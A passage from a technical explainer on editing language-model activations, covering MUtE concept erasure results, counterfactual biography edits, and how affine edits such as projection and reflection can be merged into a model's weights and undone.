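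The class is usually unknown in use, so MUtE relies on a classifier to choose the map. If the classifier is wrong, it chooses the wrong map. In the example above, it would label a toxic activation with a score of 0 as civil, so the activation would become 1 instead of −2. Recovering the original activation requires knowing which class the classifier chose, even if that class was wrong.

Saillenfest used MUtE to erase gender from BERT's activations on biographies, after which a neural network could predict gender only about as well as by always guessing the more common one. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. Two earlier nonlinear methods lowered it further, to 55.4% and 51.2%, but left smaller gender gaps. On tweets, where the concept was dialect and the task was sentiment, MUtE's accuracy was 71.0%, lower than the 73.3% and 73.1% of the same two methods. The theory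 concerns how much information survives, not how easily a classifier trained afterwards can use it.

Saillenfest also switched the gender in 628 short biographies by editing a vector that represents the whole text, then using a separate model to turn this counterfactual representation back into words. MUtE used the true labels in this experiment. BLEU measures word overlap with a correctly rewritten biography, with a maximum score of 100.

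| Edit | Gendered words that match the new gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by the difference of means | 46% | 61.0 |
| Means and covariances matched | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Affine imitation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |
| No edit, vector of the rewritten biography | 98% | 78.7 |

Saillenfest argues that the first two edits overlap more with the correct text largely because they change too little, which is probably part of the reason. But the last row shows that a vector can carry the new gender and keep most of the wording, so MUtE also changed things it should have left alone. In one biography, it changed a college's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. The affine imitation switched gender at least as well, so the nonlinear steps may not be necessary for this purpose. None of these experiments edited a language model's activations while it was generating text.

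### Merging an edit into the weights

So far, the edits have run as extra code during generation. Some can instead become part of the model. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a bias vector b. If the edit is affine, h′ = Ah + d, then applying it to the layer's output gives

A(Wx + b) + d = (AW)x + (Ab + d)

Applying an edit that maps x to Ax + d just after a linear layer with weights W and bias b is equivalent to using a linear layer with weights AW and bias Ab + d. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives this formula and one for an edit just before a linear layer, where the new weights are WA and the bias is Wd + b. For the general edit formula, A is I − βvvᵀ and d is βmv.

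Suppose a layer has the values below and receives the input (1,1).

W = [[2,1],[1,1]], b = (1,1)

The layer outputs the toxic activation (4,3). Flipping the signs in the first row of W and in the first entry of b builds in a reflection of the first coordinate about zero. The same input now gives (−4,3), with no extra step.

For a constant addition, A is the identity matrix, so only the bias changes. To build in their truthfulness edit, Li and colleagues added up the shifts that the selected heads make to the residual stream and stored the sum as the bias of the attention module's output. They released a version of Llama 2 7B with the edit built in. Llama models normally have no bias there, so the edit requires adding one.

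Projection, reflection and fixed-angle rotation are all affine, so they can also be merged into the weights. Merging a projection or reflection changes the weights by −βv(vᵀW), which is a rank-one update, meaning the product of one column and one row. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that such an update adds a fixed direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Because the update is rank-one, one can save it as a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that software can load to apply the edit and unload to undo it.

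Edits that use a gate or a target angle can't be merged into the weights, because they aren't affine maps. An affine map sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their edited versions. Gated reflection leaves a toxicity score of −4 unchanged and sends a score of 4 to −4, so an affine map that did the same would also send 0 to −4, but the gate leaves 0 unchanged. Rotation to a target angle depends on the activation's length within the plane, which is not an affine function of its coordinates.

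A gated reflection can still become part of the network, though not of an existing linear layer. For toxicity, its formula is

h′ = h − β max(ρ − m, 0)v

A single artificial neuron computes this if it takes the score as input, outputs zero below the boundary, and writes its output back along v. It would need its own place in the network and would still run for every token.

Zhu and Khalili looked for the most flexible edit that can be merged into the weights. They train a classifier whose score is a quadratic function of the activation, then move each activation in the direction that raises the score fastest. This step is affine for a quadratic score, so it can be merged, and they prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic has this property. The general edit formula is a step of this kind. If the score is −½(ρ − m)², the direction is −(ρ − m)v, and a step of size β gives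 projection when β = 1 and reflection when β = 2.

In a test on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B, the quadratic edit scored 20.4% on a measure that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, compared with 18.8% for adding the difference of means. Replacing the varying step with its average, which gives a constant vector from the same classifier, lowered the score to 13.5%. Letting the step depend on the activation therefore helped considerably, but the gain over the difference of means was small.

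### What merging saves and what it costs

Convenience is a stronger reason than speed to merge an edit, because the result is an ordinary model file that needs little or no special code. Gaintseva and colleagues emphasize that merged edits add no run-time overhead, but unmerged edits add little. In the honesty experiment, even the gated edits made no clear difference to the time per token.

But a merged edit applies to every token of every prompt, so it can't be restricted to the tokens the model writes. Herbster and colleagues can restrict their edits this way because they run them as hooks, functions that modify activations during generation.

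Restoring the original weights takes different information for each edit:

- For a constant addition, keep the added vector and subtract it from the bias.
- For a reflection, keep v and m and merge the same reflection again.
- For a fixed-angle rotation, keep the plane and the angle and merge the opposite rotation.
- For a full projection, keep v, m and the parts that the projection deleted, vᵀW and v·b.

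In the two-coordinate layer above, projection to zero replaces the first row of W with zeros, and the original row, (2,1), can't be recovered from the remaining weights. In a real layer, the deleted part has one number for each input coordinate. By a rough count, projecting every attention and MLP output in Llama 2 7B deletes 480,000 numbers, out of almost 7 billion in the model.

Merging also rounds the new weights, so even undoing a reflection may not restore the original weights exactly. If someone fine-tunes the model after the merge, reversing the edit doesn't reverse the fine-tuning. Keeping a copy of the original file avoids both problems.

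### One layer's output or the whole stream

An edit merged into a layer's weights changes only what that layer produces. *Steer2Edit* (2026) identifies the linear parts of the attention and MLP modules as the places where such edits are possible. The activation already in the residual stream bypasses these modules, and Zhu and Khalili note that this path has no weights to merge an edit into.

Except for addition, editing a module's output has a different effect from editing the stream. Adding −6 to a module's output also adds −6 to the stream. But in the example from the section on reflection, reversing an attention module's output lowered a horse score only from 12 to 8, because most of the score was already in the stream.

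The boundary must also match the place where the edit is made. Suppose the stream has a toxicity score of 51 and an MLP adds 2, making 53. Reflecting the whole stream about 50 turns 53 into 47. Reflecting only the MLP's output about 50 turns 2 into 98, which raises the total to 149. Anyone who merges an edit into a module should therefore estimate the direction and boundary from that module's outputs, then repeat the tests of effect and damage on the merged model.

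An alternative is to merge the edit into the matrices that read the stream. The attention and MLP modules each begin with such matrices, and an edit there acts on everything the module reads, whichever layer wrote it. But to have an effect like that of editing the stream, the edit has to go into every later module and into the final matrix that produces the token scores. Each module also rescales the stream before its matrices read it. This changes an activation's score by a factor that differs between activations, so a boundary at 50 in the stream doesn't correspond to any single boundary after rescaling. A boundary at zero stays at zero, because rescaling by length alone never changes a score's sign.
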